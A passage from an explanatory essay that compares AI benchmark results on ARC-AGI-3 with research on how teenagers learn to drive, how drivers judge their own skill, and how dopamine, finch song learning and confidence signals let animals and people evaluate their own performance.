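The two scores differ mainly because of memory. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second harness also keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol solved all six levels of a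 game in which no leading model had got past the first.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent on the standard harness. The proper comparison for Sol's score is Astra's 62.7 per cent. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none. For a comparison with people, however, the second harness seems fairer, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago and don't have to rely on written notes.

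Some of the machines' earlier difficulty probably came from the pictures. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games with short strings of text in place of the grids. On these versions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. The sample is small, and the rules differ slightly because some of the original puzzles depend on space. Still, people lost their advantage when the games no longer suited human vision, much as they did in the experiment by Dubey and colleagues.

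ARC Prize also observed that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and made up its own shorthand for keeping track of them. EMPA worked similarly, but its designers had supplied the rule language. Astra appears to have learned to devise one during training, which begins to answer Tsividis and colleagues' open question of whether a machine can learn such assumptions from experience.

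This is good evidence for the head-start view. Networks that need millions of actions to learn a game from scratch can, after enough training on other things, learn a new one in fewer actions than a person. It is less clear how closely that training resembled the test. The foundation suspects that developers trained models on tasks much like those in its two earlier tests, partly because one model used the tests' numbering of colours when nobody had mentioned it. If Astra had been trained on thousands of similar games, it would resemble Sutskever's student who worked through every available problem.

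Astra's success also doesn't meet Byrnes's challenge. The games are turn-based, so they don't require the timing that driving does, and Astra's head start is probably larger than a person's. OpenAI's competitors have trained models on 15 trillion tokens or more, which would take a person over 80,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night.

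## How quickly people learn to drive, and how well they judge their driving

All four explanations rest on the assumption that a teenager can drive after 10 or 20 hours of practice. When Sutskever repeated LeCun's ten-hour figure to Patel, he added "which is true". Licensing agencies and road safety researchers have measured how long learners practise and how often they crash afterwards, and some have asked learners to rate their own driving.

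### Hours of practice before the test

According to the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs Britain's driving tests, learners need an average of 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice before they are ready for the test. The insurer Collingwood quotes these figures in *How Many Hours of Practice Do You Really Need*. *How many driving lessons do I need?*, a guide from another insurer, Howden, attributes figures of 44 and 20 hours to the agency. Learners still fail about half of tests. Howden gives pass rates of 55.8 per cent for 17-year-olds and about 48 per cent for people aged 19 to 26, without separating first attempts from retakes.

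Learners elsewhere often practise less. The doctoral thesis *Finnish novice drivers' competences* (Mynttinen, 2010) compares candidates who took their tests in 2006 and 2007.

| Country | Candidates | Average practice (hours) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland (first attempts) | 2,739 | 16 | 80.2% |
| Netherlands | 239 | 32.3 | 55.5% |
| Sweden (first attempts) | 805 | 62.6 | 64% |

The Finnish average is close to the 15 hours LeCun gave in 2018. Since it is an average, some candidates probably passed after ten or twelve. Each country sets its own test, so the table doesn't show that Finns learn faster. Mynttinen considers 16 hours very little, and cites a recommendation of at least 120 hours with an instructor before anyone drives alone.

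Many American states set a minimum for supervised practice. California requires 50 hours and Virginia 45, but not every family complies. Researchers in Virginia recorded how much learners drove in cars fitted with instruments. In the group that drove less, the average was 17 hours, compared with 52.7 in the group that drove more, according to the National Academies' *Outcomes of Variability in Teen Driving Experience and Exposure* (2025). (Some of the first group may also have practised in other cars.)

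So ten hours is too low for a typical learner, who in Britain needs about six or seven times that. This hardly affects the comparison with machines, because even LeCun's lower estimate for them, hundreds of thousands of hours, is thousands of times more than 67 hours.

### Crash risk after the test

Newly licensed drivers have passed a test, but they are much more likely to crash than experienced drivers. Mayhew, Simpson and Pak (2003), in *Changes in collision rates among novice drivers during the first months*, tracked new drivers' collisions month by month and found that the rate fell most steeply in the first six months. In its 2011 study of North Carolina crash records, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety notes that studies in several countries have found a sharp decline in crashes over the first 6 to 18 months, whatever age people start driving. Practice, and not only growing up,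 must therefore account for much of the improvement.

A review by the British research organisation TRL suggests that the first 1,000 miles after the driving test, or about 33 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour, may matter most. If TRL is right, some of the most important learning happens after Sutskever's teenager is supposed to have finished.

Pnina Gershon and colleagues (2018) used cameras and sensors to follow 90 Virginia teenagers from their first supervised drives through their first year of driving alone. They also recorded 131 parents driving the same cars on similar roads. While a parent sat beside them, the teenagers had about as many crashes and near misses as adults did. In the first three months after getting their licences, they were eight times more likely to have a crash or near miss than in the three months before, according to NICHD's *Teen crash risk highest during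 first three months after getting driver's license*. They were also four times more likely to accelerate rapidly, brake suddenly or turn hard.

The teenagers were no less skilled once they had their licences, but their parents were no longer in the car. A parent can point out a hazard, suggest an easier route or object to the speed, so parents were partly responsible for the low rate of near misses during practice. The rise in hard braking and sharp turns may also mean that some teenagers took risks on purpose once nobody was watching. In that case, they recognised the danger but cared less about it than their parents did.

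Gershon's study conflicts with the licensing records on one important point, because the rate of crashes and near misses did not fall during the teenagers' first year of driving alone. The researchers remarked that it should have fallen if the teenagers were learning from experience. But near misses, in which a driver avoids a collision at the last moment, probably make up most of the study's count, since ninety teenagers have few actual crashes in a year. Novices may get better at avoiding collisions without getting into dangerous situations any less often. The licensing records are better evidence about crashes themselves because they cover far more drivers.

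Learning to drive safely takes much longer than learning to pass the driving test. The review *Technology-Based Interventions, Assessments, and Solutions for Safe Driving Training for Adolescents* describes another study with instrumented cars, in which teenagers' risk of a crash or near miss over their first 18 months of driving was almost four times that of adults. Mynttinen cites Finnish research in which new drivers took three years to bring their accident risk down to the average.

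### Controlling the car and anticipating hazards

Learners improve faster at some parts of driving than at others. In Finland and the Netherlands, examiners gave candidates their highest marks for controlling the car and for showing consideration to pedestrians and cyclists. Mynttinen also analysed the marks of 440,472 Finns who passed at the first attempt between 2000 and 2009. Throughout the decade, recognising and avoiding risks ranked fifth of six skills, above only economical driving, although Finnish instructors had been trying to improve it.

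Candidates are good with cyclists but poor with risks, and Mynttinen suggests this is because people learn concrete skills faster than abstract ones. Drivers can see a cyclist, but they have to infer many hazards, such as a child who may be about to follow a ball into the road.

Experiments with film clips also show that experience improves anticipation. *Personality Traits and Beliefs About Peers' On-Road Behaviors*, a study of young moped riders, describes three earlier experiments in which experienced drivers spotted developing hazards in road scenes more accurately than novices. Novices may also have less attention to spare for spotting hazards. Mourant and Rockwell found in 1972 that, compared with experienced drivers, novices looked at the road closer to the car and checked their mirrors less, presumably because they were still busy keeping the car in its lane.

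Mynttinen thinks feedback explains much of the difference in learning speed. A driver who turns the wheel sees at once where the car goes, whereas someone who decides to drive home tired, or with rowdy friends, makes that decision once and usually gets no feedback on it. He groups recognising hazards with steering, as a skill that gets constant feedback, but this seems to overstate how much feedback drivers get about hazards. A driver who passes a parked van without considering that a child might step out from behind it will nearly always get away with it, and each uneventful pass adds misleading evidence that the habit is safe. In terms of the kerb example, there is no prediction error, so the driver's estimate of the danger doesn't change.

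Mayhew and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. Crashes in which a car ran off the road or hit only an obstacle were among those that declined fastest, and a driver can often learn to prevent them from the feel and sight of the car's movement. Crashes at night and at weekends also fell quickly, but that may have more to do with how people drive when they go out. The inborn reactions that Marblestone and Byrnes describe should be strongest near kerbs and in sharp bends, so they may help explain why novices improve so fast there. But these reactions evidently did not stop newly licensed drivers from running off the road.

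### How learners mark their own driving

Sutskever also said that learners sense immediately how badly they are driving. The best-known finding about how drivers judge themselves is that they overrate their skill. Svenson (1981) asked American and Swedish drivers, many of them students, to compare themselves with the other people in the experiment. Of the Americans, 93 per cent placed themselves in the more skilful half, as did 69 per cent of the Swedes. But they were mostly guessing, because they had never seen the others drive, and a learner can notice a bad turn without comparing themselves with anyone.

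A fairer test is to compare learners' marks with an examiner's. *Self-assessed driver competence among novice drivers* (Mynttinen, Sundstroem and colleagues, 2009) made this comparison for the Finnish and Dutch candidates in the table. Before the test, candidates marked themselves from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on each of six skills, and the examiner later used the same scale. Between 40 and 50 per cent of candidates gave themselves the same marks as the examiner, and 30 to 40 per cent marked themselves too high. The thesis gives a wider range for overestimation, from 33.3 per cent in Finland to 48.9 per cent in the Netherlands. Men were no more overconfident than women, and younger candidates were no more overconfident than older ones.

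These results look respectable, but exact agreement is a weak test when most marks are similar. Suppose that candidates and examiners both give a 4 in 60 per cent of cases, and a 3 or a 5 in 20 per cent each, and that the candidates have no idea how well they drive. They will still agree

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44 per cent

of the time. The researchers also found that candidates who failed were more likely to have overestimated themselves. That too would happen if candidates were guessing, because the lower the examiner's mark, the more likely a guess is to be above it. Neither result shows that candidates could tell good driving from bad.

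The examiners may also be wrong. They see a nervous candidate drive once, and Mynttinen reports that their marks for different skills tend to rise and fall together, as if a general impression influenced them all. He also notes that test results predict later accidents poorly. Some candidates whose marks differed from the examiner's may have known their own driving better than the examiner did.

In Sweden, between 58 and 70 per cent of candidates overestimated themselves, even though they had practised about four times as long as the Finns. Part of the difference may be due to the method. The Swedes rated their confidence from 1 to 10, their examiners used a three-point scale, and the researchers converted one into the other. Mynttinen attributes the difference to Finnish driving schools, which teach self-assessment and have learners rate themselves at the start of the course, twice during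 it and at the end. The Swedish and Dutch candidates had no such practice. If he is right, people learn to judge their driving partly by having someone correct their judgements, and more driving practice alone is not enough.

In *Self-preserving assessments of skill?*, Groeger and Grande asked more than 300 drivers to compare their ability with a novice's. Those who had driven longest without an accident or a penalty on their licence rated themselves highest. A clean record is some evidence of skill, but crashes are so rare that even a poor driver can go years without one. Drivers who judge themselves by accidents are relying on something like an outcome reward that is rarely given, and they will often mistake luck for skill.

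In *Young drivers' overestimation of their own skill*, Gregersen (1996) showed that the type of training affects confidence. He randomly divided 53 learners into two groups and gave each 30 minutes of training in a car equipped to slide as if on ice. One group practised braking and swerving around an obstacle until they did it as well as they could. The other group used the same manoeuvres to discover how limited and unpredictable their skill was. A week later, the first group rated their skill more highly than the second, but the two groups performed equally well.

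The experiment compared two kinds of training, so one lesson may have made learners more confident, or the other may have made them less so. People often describe only the first possibility, that training raised confidence without raising skill. With only 53 people, the experiment could also have missed a small difference in skill. Even so, half an hour was enough to create a gap between how good the learners thought they were and how good they were. Learners who perform a manoeuvre well several times in a row on a practice track feel they are making progress, but they can't feel whether they will still have the skill next week. Norway has since replaced slippery-road practice in its compulsory course with demonstrations of the risks.

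### What the feeling at the wheel might be

Everyone in these studies had already had some lessons, and they were rating their ability in general. Sutskever was talking about the feeling during a drive that it is going badly. Traffic psychologists have developed several theories about this feeling to explain how fast people drive and how much room they leave.

The Finnish psychologists Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala proposed in the 1970s that drivers normally feel no risk. They keep a safety margin, such as a distance from the kerb or the car in front, and feel alarm only when the margin becomes too small. Then they slow down or steer away until the alarm stops. On this theory, experience can make drivers less careful. If they repeatedly let the margin get too small and nothing bad happens, the alarm fades and a smaller margin starts to feel normal.

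The Irish psychologist Ray Fuller argues in *Towards a general theory of driver behaviour* (2005) that drivers compare what the road demands with what they can do, and adjust their speed to keep the task from becoming too hard. He found that when people watched films of the same road at increasing speeds, their feeling of risk rose along with their rating of the difficulty. Their estimates of the chance of a crash followed a different pattern, staying near zero at lower speeds.

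Fuller's theory helps explain how someone in a first lesson could know at once that they were driving badly. Moving off at walking pace takes all their attention, the engine stalls, and they can feel that the task exceeds their ability. But this feeling doesn't alert them to a danger they haven't noticed. Driving past the parked van feels easy to a novice because they aren't looking for a child. So a learner can notice a clumsy gear change but miss a much more serious mistake.

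Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink turned felt risk into a formula in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model* (2020). They imagine a field spread over the road in front of the car. At each point, the field's height represents how strongly the driver believes that the car could end up there. It is narrow and high just in front of the bonnet, and becomes wider and lower further away, because the driver is less sure where the car will be by then. It bends when the driver turns the wheel and stretches forward as the car speeds up. A second map gives every point a cost, which is low for open road and high for a kerb or another car. The felt risk is then

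felt risk = the sum, over all points ahead, of (belief that the car could end up there × cost of being there)

If the total goes above a threshold, the simulated driver steers or slows down to reduce it. Slowing down shortens the field, which may then no longer reach the obstacle.

Suppose hitting a kerb has a severity of 100, and drivers slow down when the risk they feel exceeds 5. An experienced driver who sees a 2 per cent chance of reaching the kerb feels a risk of 2 and carries on. A novice who doubts their steering and puts the chance at 10 per cent feels a risk of 10 and slows down. But a novice who steers just as unsteadily and is as confident as the experienced driver also feels a risk of 2. Felt risk therefore depends partly on how drivers judge their own skill, and overconfidence makes it too low.

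The model's behaviour matched published findings on human drivers in seven kinds of situation, including bends, narrow lanes, overtaking and oncoming traffic. That is impressive for one simple rule, but the researchers chose the costs and the shape of the field, so the simulated driver never has to learn them. The field is in effect a crude world model, and the cost map plays the role of LeCun's intrinsic cost. A teenager who has ridden a bicycle could already know most of the cost map before a first driving lesson, since a lorry is as dangerous to a cyclist as to a driver. The teenager would have to relearn the field, because a car is wider and heavier than a bicycle and takes longer to stop.

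In Gershon's study, teenagers drove less riskily at night and on wet roads than by day and on dry ones, so they apparently allowed for the harder conditions. They do less well with subtler changes. De Craen and colleagues (2008) showed people pairs of photographs of nearly identical traffic scenes, one made more complicated by an extra detail, and asked how fast they would drive in each. Novices were less likely than experienced drivers to choose a lower speed for the more complicated scene. Overconfident drivers, whom the researchers identified by comparing people's confidence with the result of a drive on real roads, were also less likely to do so. *Overestimation of Skills Affects Drivers' Adaptation to Task Demands* describes the same kind of comparison with 130 drivers, 83 of them novices. These findings suggest that people who misjudge their skill also fail to sense when they should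 slow down, although choosing a speed for a photograph is not the same as driving.

### How much help a learner gets

A real learner has an instructor who describes mistakes as they happen, brakes if necessary, and chooses roads that the learner can nearly manage, whereas the teenager in Sutskever's example improves without a teacher. In its current advice, *Driving skills what's changed on the Ready to Pass website and why* (2026), the DVSA tells learners to book a test only when their instructor agrees that they are ready.

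Learners who get more of this help do better. In surveys reported in DVSA's *How we've improved the Ready to Pass website* (2023), 65 per cent of those who had taken a full mock test passed, compared with 47 per cent of those who had not. Learners who combine lessons with private practice are 1.5 times more likely to pass than those who have no private practice, according to the agency's *Helping parents understand the learning to drive process* (2022). Those who took no lessons before their theory test were 25 per cent more likely to fail the driving test first time. These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the success, because the surveys are voluntary and learners who arrange a mock test may be better prepared in other ways.

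The road also gives drivers feedback. Lane markings show them, many times a second, how far the car has drifted and in which direction, so the correction is obvious. Much of a learner's apparent sense of how the drive is going could come just from watching the lines. Where drivers judge badly, engineers sometimes add a signal, such as the chevrons painted on some motorways to show how much space to leave behind the car in front. Other road users also give feedback by sounding their horns, as do passengers who gasp or grab the door handle.

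Teenagers can ignore some of this feedback if nobody they care about hears it. In an experiment described in the review of driving technology, one group had a device in the car that warned them immediately about risky driving. A second group had the same device, but their families also received weekly reports and could see their scores, and this worked better. Both groups got the same information while they drove, so the difference must have come from what the parents knew or did, which a better value function would not have supplied.

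People learn to control a car in tens of hours, and in Finland many pass a driving test after about 16 hours. They learn with a teacher beside them, on roads designed to make their errors visible, and they still crash more often than other drivers for months or years. Ten hours is a fair estimate of how long some people take to learn basic control, but most learners need more time to pass a test and far more to drive safely alone.

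Sutskever's claim about self-judgement is harder to settle. Learners probably notice at once when they stall or drift, but their ratings of their own skill are unreliable, and they often fail to notice hazards. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to ask people in their first lesson to judge each manoeuvre as they finished it, and compare the answers with readings from the car's instruments. Psychologists have run similar experiments in the laboratory, with much simpler tasks.

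## How people judge their performance without a teacher

A driver can notice a bad turn without help only if she has a standard for a good turn and some signal that this one fell short. Neuroscientists know a fair amount about the signal, mostly from recordings in animals. It is harder to find out where the standard comes from, and the most detailed evidence is from young finches learning to sing.

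### Dopamine as a prediction error

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes recordings from dopamine cells deep in the brains of monkeys. When a small light came on, a monkey could touch a lever to get a drop of juice. At first, most of the cells fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on instead of when the juice arrived. If a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells' firing dropped well below its usual rate when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light.

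The formula for prediction errors produces the same pattern. Suppose the juice is a reward of 1, γ is 1, and the monkey cannot tell when the light will come on.

| Event | Value before | Reward | Value after | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Light, after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Juice, after training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No juice, after training | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

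Sutton and Barto had proposed this learning method in the early 1980s without such recordings to guide them. The match between the method and the recordings persuaded many neuroscientists that dopamine cells send prediction errors to other parts of the brain, which use them to improve their forecasts and choose better actions.

The theory also explains an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light means food, and experimenters then add a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the food no longer surprises it. Similarly, a learner driver whose instructor always points out hazards first may learn to rely on the instructor's voice and pay less attention to the road.

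### Challenges to this reading

Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) call the original theory "probably too simple" in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*. One challenge concerns how much an animal learns from each experience. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirty mice that a short tone meant sugar water. One group got a tone and a reward about once a minute, 50 times a day. The other got them every ten minutes, 6 times a day.

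On average, the first group began licking in response to the tone after 94 pairings, and the second after 8.8. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 pairings in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Both groups took about the same total time to learn, so the first group apparently learned nothing extra from nine-tenths of its rewards. Standard prediction-error models can fit these results with a higher learning rate for the second group, but they don't explain why the rate should rise in exact proportion to the gap between rewards.

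The result also shows that measures of sample efficiency can be misleading. The second group learned ten times as efficiently when measured by examples but no more efficiently when measured by hours, even though both groups were the same kind of mice learning the same thing.

Burke and colleagues think that mice learn backwards, by checking after each reward which events came before it. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* that mice learn by predicting forward from cue to reward. They gave mice extra rewards that did not follow the usual cue. The mice's response to that cue weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when a different cue came before them. Forward prediction explains this well, because rewards without warning make a mouse expect a reward at any moment, so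 the usual cue adds little. Looking back alone would not explain the difference, because the usual cue is missing before both kinds of extra reward.

The commentary *what dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) interprets this as confirming the prediction-error theory. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that this conclusion is premature because the mice may have treated the two cues as alike. If so, an announced reward would still count towards the usual cue's link with reward. Both sides accept the basic recordings but disagree about the calculation behind them.

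Other experiments suggest that dopamine helps animals learn about more than value. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine also tracked rats' errors in predicting cues that had no value to them. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* found that artificial bursts of dopamine helped rats link a cue to what followed without making the cue itself attractive. Some dopamine signals may therefore help to train a world model.

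*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports that dopamine in one region of the mouse brain rose when the animal responded to a sound with a movement it had been unlikely to make. This signal had nothing to do with success, and it did not depend on the size of the reward. When the researchers triggered it artificially, the mice became more likely to repeat the movement. The signal seems to turn repeated actions into habits, whether good or bad. A driver who always passes parked vans too closely could strengthen the habit just by repeating it.

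### How a finch marks its own song

The monkeys and mice worked for juice or sugar, but a violinist gets no such reward for playing in tune. Whether a note is good or bad depends on which note the player was aiming for.

Young male zebra finches also have to judge their own performance. Each memorises the song of an adult male, then practises until his own song resembles it. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues tested whether dopamine cells respond to the quality of the song. They chose one syllable in the song of each of 26 adult birds. At random, on average 44 per cent of the times a bird sang its chosen syllable, a computer played a twentieth of a second of other sound over it, so the bird heard what sounded like its own mistake. The added sound was no louder than normal song, and for some birds it was a piece of another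 of their own syllables.

Of the 125 cells recorded, 17 responded to the distortion. Their firing rate fell by an average of 75 per cent, starting about 60 milliseconds after the distortion began. When the syllable was left undistorted, the same cells fired 77 per cent faster when the distortion would have come. The bird had sung and heard its ordinary song, so the increase only makes sense if the bird expected to hear something worse. The researchers could show that 14 of the 125 cells sent signals to Area X, a region that finches need for learning to sing, and 13 of these 14 were among the responsive cells.

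In ten birds, the researchers then distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, and the bird has learned how often each syllable is clean, the prediction errors can be compared with the cells' activity.

| | Often distorted (49%) | Seldom distorted (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean syllable: prediction error | +0.49 | +0.20 |
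| Clean syllable: change in firing | +67% | +22% |
| Distorted syllable: prediction error | −0.51 | −0.80 |
| Distorted syllable: change in firing | −59% | −63% |

The responses to clean syllables fit well, since the less expected success produced about three times the increase. With distorted syllables, the rarer mistake should have produced a clearly larger fall, but it did not. Dopamine cells in mammals have the same limitation when a reward is missing. They fire slowly even at rest, so their firing can't fall much further to signal how bad something was.

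To check whether the birds were reacting to the added sound because they disliked it, Gadagkar and colleagues played recordings of distorted and undistorted song to birds that were not singing. The cells responded to both in the same way. Loud noise isn't always unpleasant to finches, either. *Shared mechanisms of auditory and non-auditory vocal learning in the songbird brain* cites an experiment in which bursts of noise made birds prefer the perch that triggered them. According to the same paper, noise during singing can startle a bird into stopping, so experiments that use noise bursts are harder to interpret than those that use pieces of the bird's own song.

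### A reward measured against a learned standard

A finch's reward is how closely the song it hears itself sing matches the song it remembers. Nobody delivers this reward, and the genome cannot specify it in full, because each bird copies a particular adult. Evolution presumably supplied the urge to copy and the circuits for doing it, and the adult supplied the song to match. The Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017) explains that the bird also compares each attempt with the quality it expects from its recent practice. The remembered song is therefore part of the reward function, and the expected quality is a simple value function.

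This arrangement would let a learner judge itself as soon as practice begins, because it had already learned the standard by listening. Similarly, a teenager who has spent years watching other people drive could know from the first lesson what a smooth stop feels like, and could tell that their own was rough.

Exactly how a brain makes the comparison is still unclear. Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014), in *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, found an area that receives sound signals and connects to the dopamine cells. It responded to disrupted song only while the bird was singing, and birds with damage there learned poorly. Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is its own reward*, propose how such an area could come to detect mistakes:

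1. While the young bird listens to the adult, its hearing circuits also receive timing signals from the region that will later control its singing.
2. The connections between cells change until these signals cancel the expected sound, so the adult's song produces little activity.
3. When the bird sings, the same timing signals cancel whatever matches the adult's song. The activity that remains is a measure of the mistake.

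In a computer model, this circuit produced error signals resembling those recorded in real finches, and a simple learning program used them to copy a song. The same circuit remembers the song and evaluates the attempt, so the model needs no separate evaluator. It also needs no reward during the listening stage.

### Learning the song for the first time

The birds in the 2016 experiment were adults defending a song they already knew. *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues, 2025) followed six young males from 61 to 100 days of age, while their songs were still developing. They had lived apart from other finches since they were about 47 days old, and the researchers did not distort anything. The researchers measured how close each attempt at a syllable came to the bird's eventual adult version, and compared this with the bird's previous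 11 attempts.

Dopamine in Area X rose after the best tenth of attempts for 24 of the 25 syllables studied, and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. Over the syllables as a whole, the signal followed this rule:

dopamine response ≈ quality of this attempt − weighted average of recent attempts

The more recent an attempt, the more it counted. The same attempt could therefore raise dopamine in a bird that had been singing badly and lower it in one that had been singing well. This would help with the problem that Byrnes raised about discouraged beginners, since even a poor singer gets a positive signal for about half of his attempts. (The Duke University recordings mentioned earlier point to a second signal that rewards practice itself.)

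Measuring quality against the bird's own adult song may be circular. If dopamine strengthened arbitrary variations, the song would drift towards them, and early attempts that resembled the adult song would still have had high dopamine. Kasdin and colleagues partly address this problem by showing that when a bird was adding an element of the adult tutor's syllable to his own, attempts with the element came with more dopamine than those without it.

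They also found that dopamine predicted how the song would change later the same day, but they did not alter the dopamine to see whether the song would change too. Other researchers came close to this test with young finches whose Area X had lost its dopamine. These birds copied their tutors poorly, according to the review *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds*. But *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* suggests that dopamine may also affect how hard a bird tries, so the poor copying doesn't prove that the birds were missing a teaching signal.

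Finches need a lot of practice even though they judge their own singing accurately. One bird in the study by Gadagkar and colleagues sang a single syllable 49,716 times in 23 days. If a young bird practises as much, he sings each syllable about 100,000 times in the seven weeks it takes to perfect his song. Accurate self-judgment evidently isn't enough to make learning fast, so a teenager who learns to steer in ten hours must have some other advantage as well.

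### The brain's response to its own mistakes

Researchers can rarely record from dopamine cells in people, but electrodes on the scalp pick up a response to mistakes called the error-related negativity. In 1993, William Gehring and colleagues published an experiment in which people had to quickly identify the middle letter in rows such as HHSHH. When someone responded with the wrong hand, the voltage over the front of the head dropped within about a tenth of a second. No feedback had arrived by then, so the brain must have compared the response with one the person already knew to be correct. The drop was larger when the researchers asked for accuracy than when they asked for speed.

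In 2009, Clemens Maidhof and colleagues reported something similar in skilled pianists. About a tenth of a second before the pianists played a wrong note, their brain activity differed from normal, and they pressed the key more softly than usual. In a later experiment, the researchers secretly changed some of the notes pianists heard as they played. The changed notes produced a negative voltage about a fifth of a second later, which was larger when the pianists were playing than when they were only listening. This resembles the result in finches, whose dopamine cells responded to distortion only during singing.

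Clay Holroyd and Michael Coles proposed in 2002 that the voltage drop occurs when a fall in dopamine reaches the front of the brain. In their experiment, people learned by trial and error which button went with each picture. At first the voltage drop came after the feedback. As people learned, it moved to the moment when they pressed the wrong button, much as the monkeys' dopamine response moved from the juice to the light. Gadagkar and colleagues also think that the two signals may be related, though scalp electrodes cannot confirm it.

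Holroyd and Coles's result shows the limits of this kind of self-evaluation, because people could detect their own mistakes only after feedback had taught them the right answers. The experienced pianists and the people reading letters already knew them, since they were making slips in tasks they had mastered. A driver in a first lesson can recognise a stall or a drift towards the kerb as a mistake, but can't tell that they are passing a parked van too fast, because they haven't yet learned what speed is right.

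### Confidence as a reward

People can also improve when nobody tells them whether they were right. Matthias Guggenmos and colleagues studied this in *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback* (2016). About 30 people in a brain scanner made difficult judgements about the orientation of visual patterns and said how confident they were. The researchers suspected that confidence was taking the place of reward. Activity in brain regions that normally respond to reward did track how confident people expected to be and how far their actual confidence differed from that. The people with the strongest signal of this difference also improved the most.

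People could learn from their own confidence, even though it seems to add no information about the right answer. Some glimpses of a faint pattern are clearer than others, and people tend to be both more accurate and more confident when they see it clearly. If high confidence makes them rely more on whichever features of the image they were using, they will gradually come to favor the useful ones.

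Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues (2022), in *The value of confidence*, extended the test to choices between options that paid different amounts. People learned from feedback at first, and then went on choosing for a while without seeing what they had won. During these periods they became more confident and more consistent, although they had learned nothing new about the payments. The researchers compared several explanations, including that people's estimates stay the same without feedback or fade. The best fit came from a model in which an option's value changes in proportion to

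confidence in this choice − average confidence in recent choices

An example shows when such a rule helps. Suppose that a learner is right 70 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 0.8 when right and 0.6 when wrong. Average confidence is then

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74

A correct choice produces an average error of +0.06 and a wrong one −0.14, so the learner slowly improves. If confidence were the same for right and wrong choices, the average error would be zero for both. If the two confidence figures were reversed, average confidence would be 0.66, the average errors would be −0.06 for correct choices and +0.14 for wrong ones, and practice would make the learner worse.

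Adding 0.1 to every confidence rating changes none of these errors, because the average rises by the same amount. Under this rule, general overconfidence does not harm learning, which depends on whether people feel less confident when they are wrong. So drivers who overrate their general skill, as many in Svenson's study seemed to, might still have a usable sense of which turns have gone badly.

The danger is greatest when people feel sure of a mistake. The rise in consistency that Ptasczynski and colleagues observed would happen whether or not someone's favourite option was the best one. Someone who prefers an option because of early luck feels sure when choosing it, so they value it more and become surer still. Feedback would normally break this cycle, but confidence can also weaken the effect of feedback. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage and colleagues (2020)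 showed people further evidence after they had made a decision. If people had been confident, their brains processed supporting evidence more strongly and hardly registered evidence against the decision.

For a learner driver, confidence is therefore probably a good guide to steering but a poor one to hazards such as the parked van.

### Adopting a goal on instruction

People can adopt a standard in seconds by being told it, whereas a finch spends weeks memorising its own. *Executive function assigns value to novel goal-congruent outcomes* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the brain treats reaching such a goal as a real reward. Before each choice, people saw two new abstract images, one of which was labelled as the goal. They had to find out by trial and error which choices led to goal images. People learned from these images, which produced reward-like signals in the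 brain's dopamine circuits. Activity in frontal brain areas involved in holding instructions in mind seemed to help shape these signals.

*Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2025) examined how much mental effort people need to judge their own success. In each block of the task, people learned which of three keys went with each of six pictures, with 12 attempts per picture. In some blocks, a correct key earned "+1". In others, it produced the goal image, which people had seen with its label at the start of that attempt. They also had to press another key to "collect" each success, which showed whether they had recognised it.

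In the first experiment, 54 students learned less well from goal images than from points, even when a block had only one goal image. Learning got steadily worse with two, three or four different goals in a block. Yet people collected goal images about as accurately as points, however many goals there were, so they knew when they had succeeded. Molinaro and Collins explain the weaker learning by working memory, the small store that holds information in use. Keeping track of the goals takes up space that people also need for learning which key to press.

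In the second experiment, with 51 students, each block had four goal images and four others. The images differed in shape, colour and fill. In some blocks a simple rule separated the goal images from the rest, such as all the goal images being filled in. In others, people had to consider all three features. Every goal appeared equally often in both kinds of block, but people learned better when there was a simple rule, though nobody had told them to look for one. Molinaro and Collins call this reward function compression, in which people replace a list of successful outcomes with a short rule that they can store in long-term memory and apply without effort.

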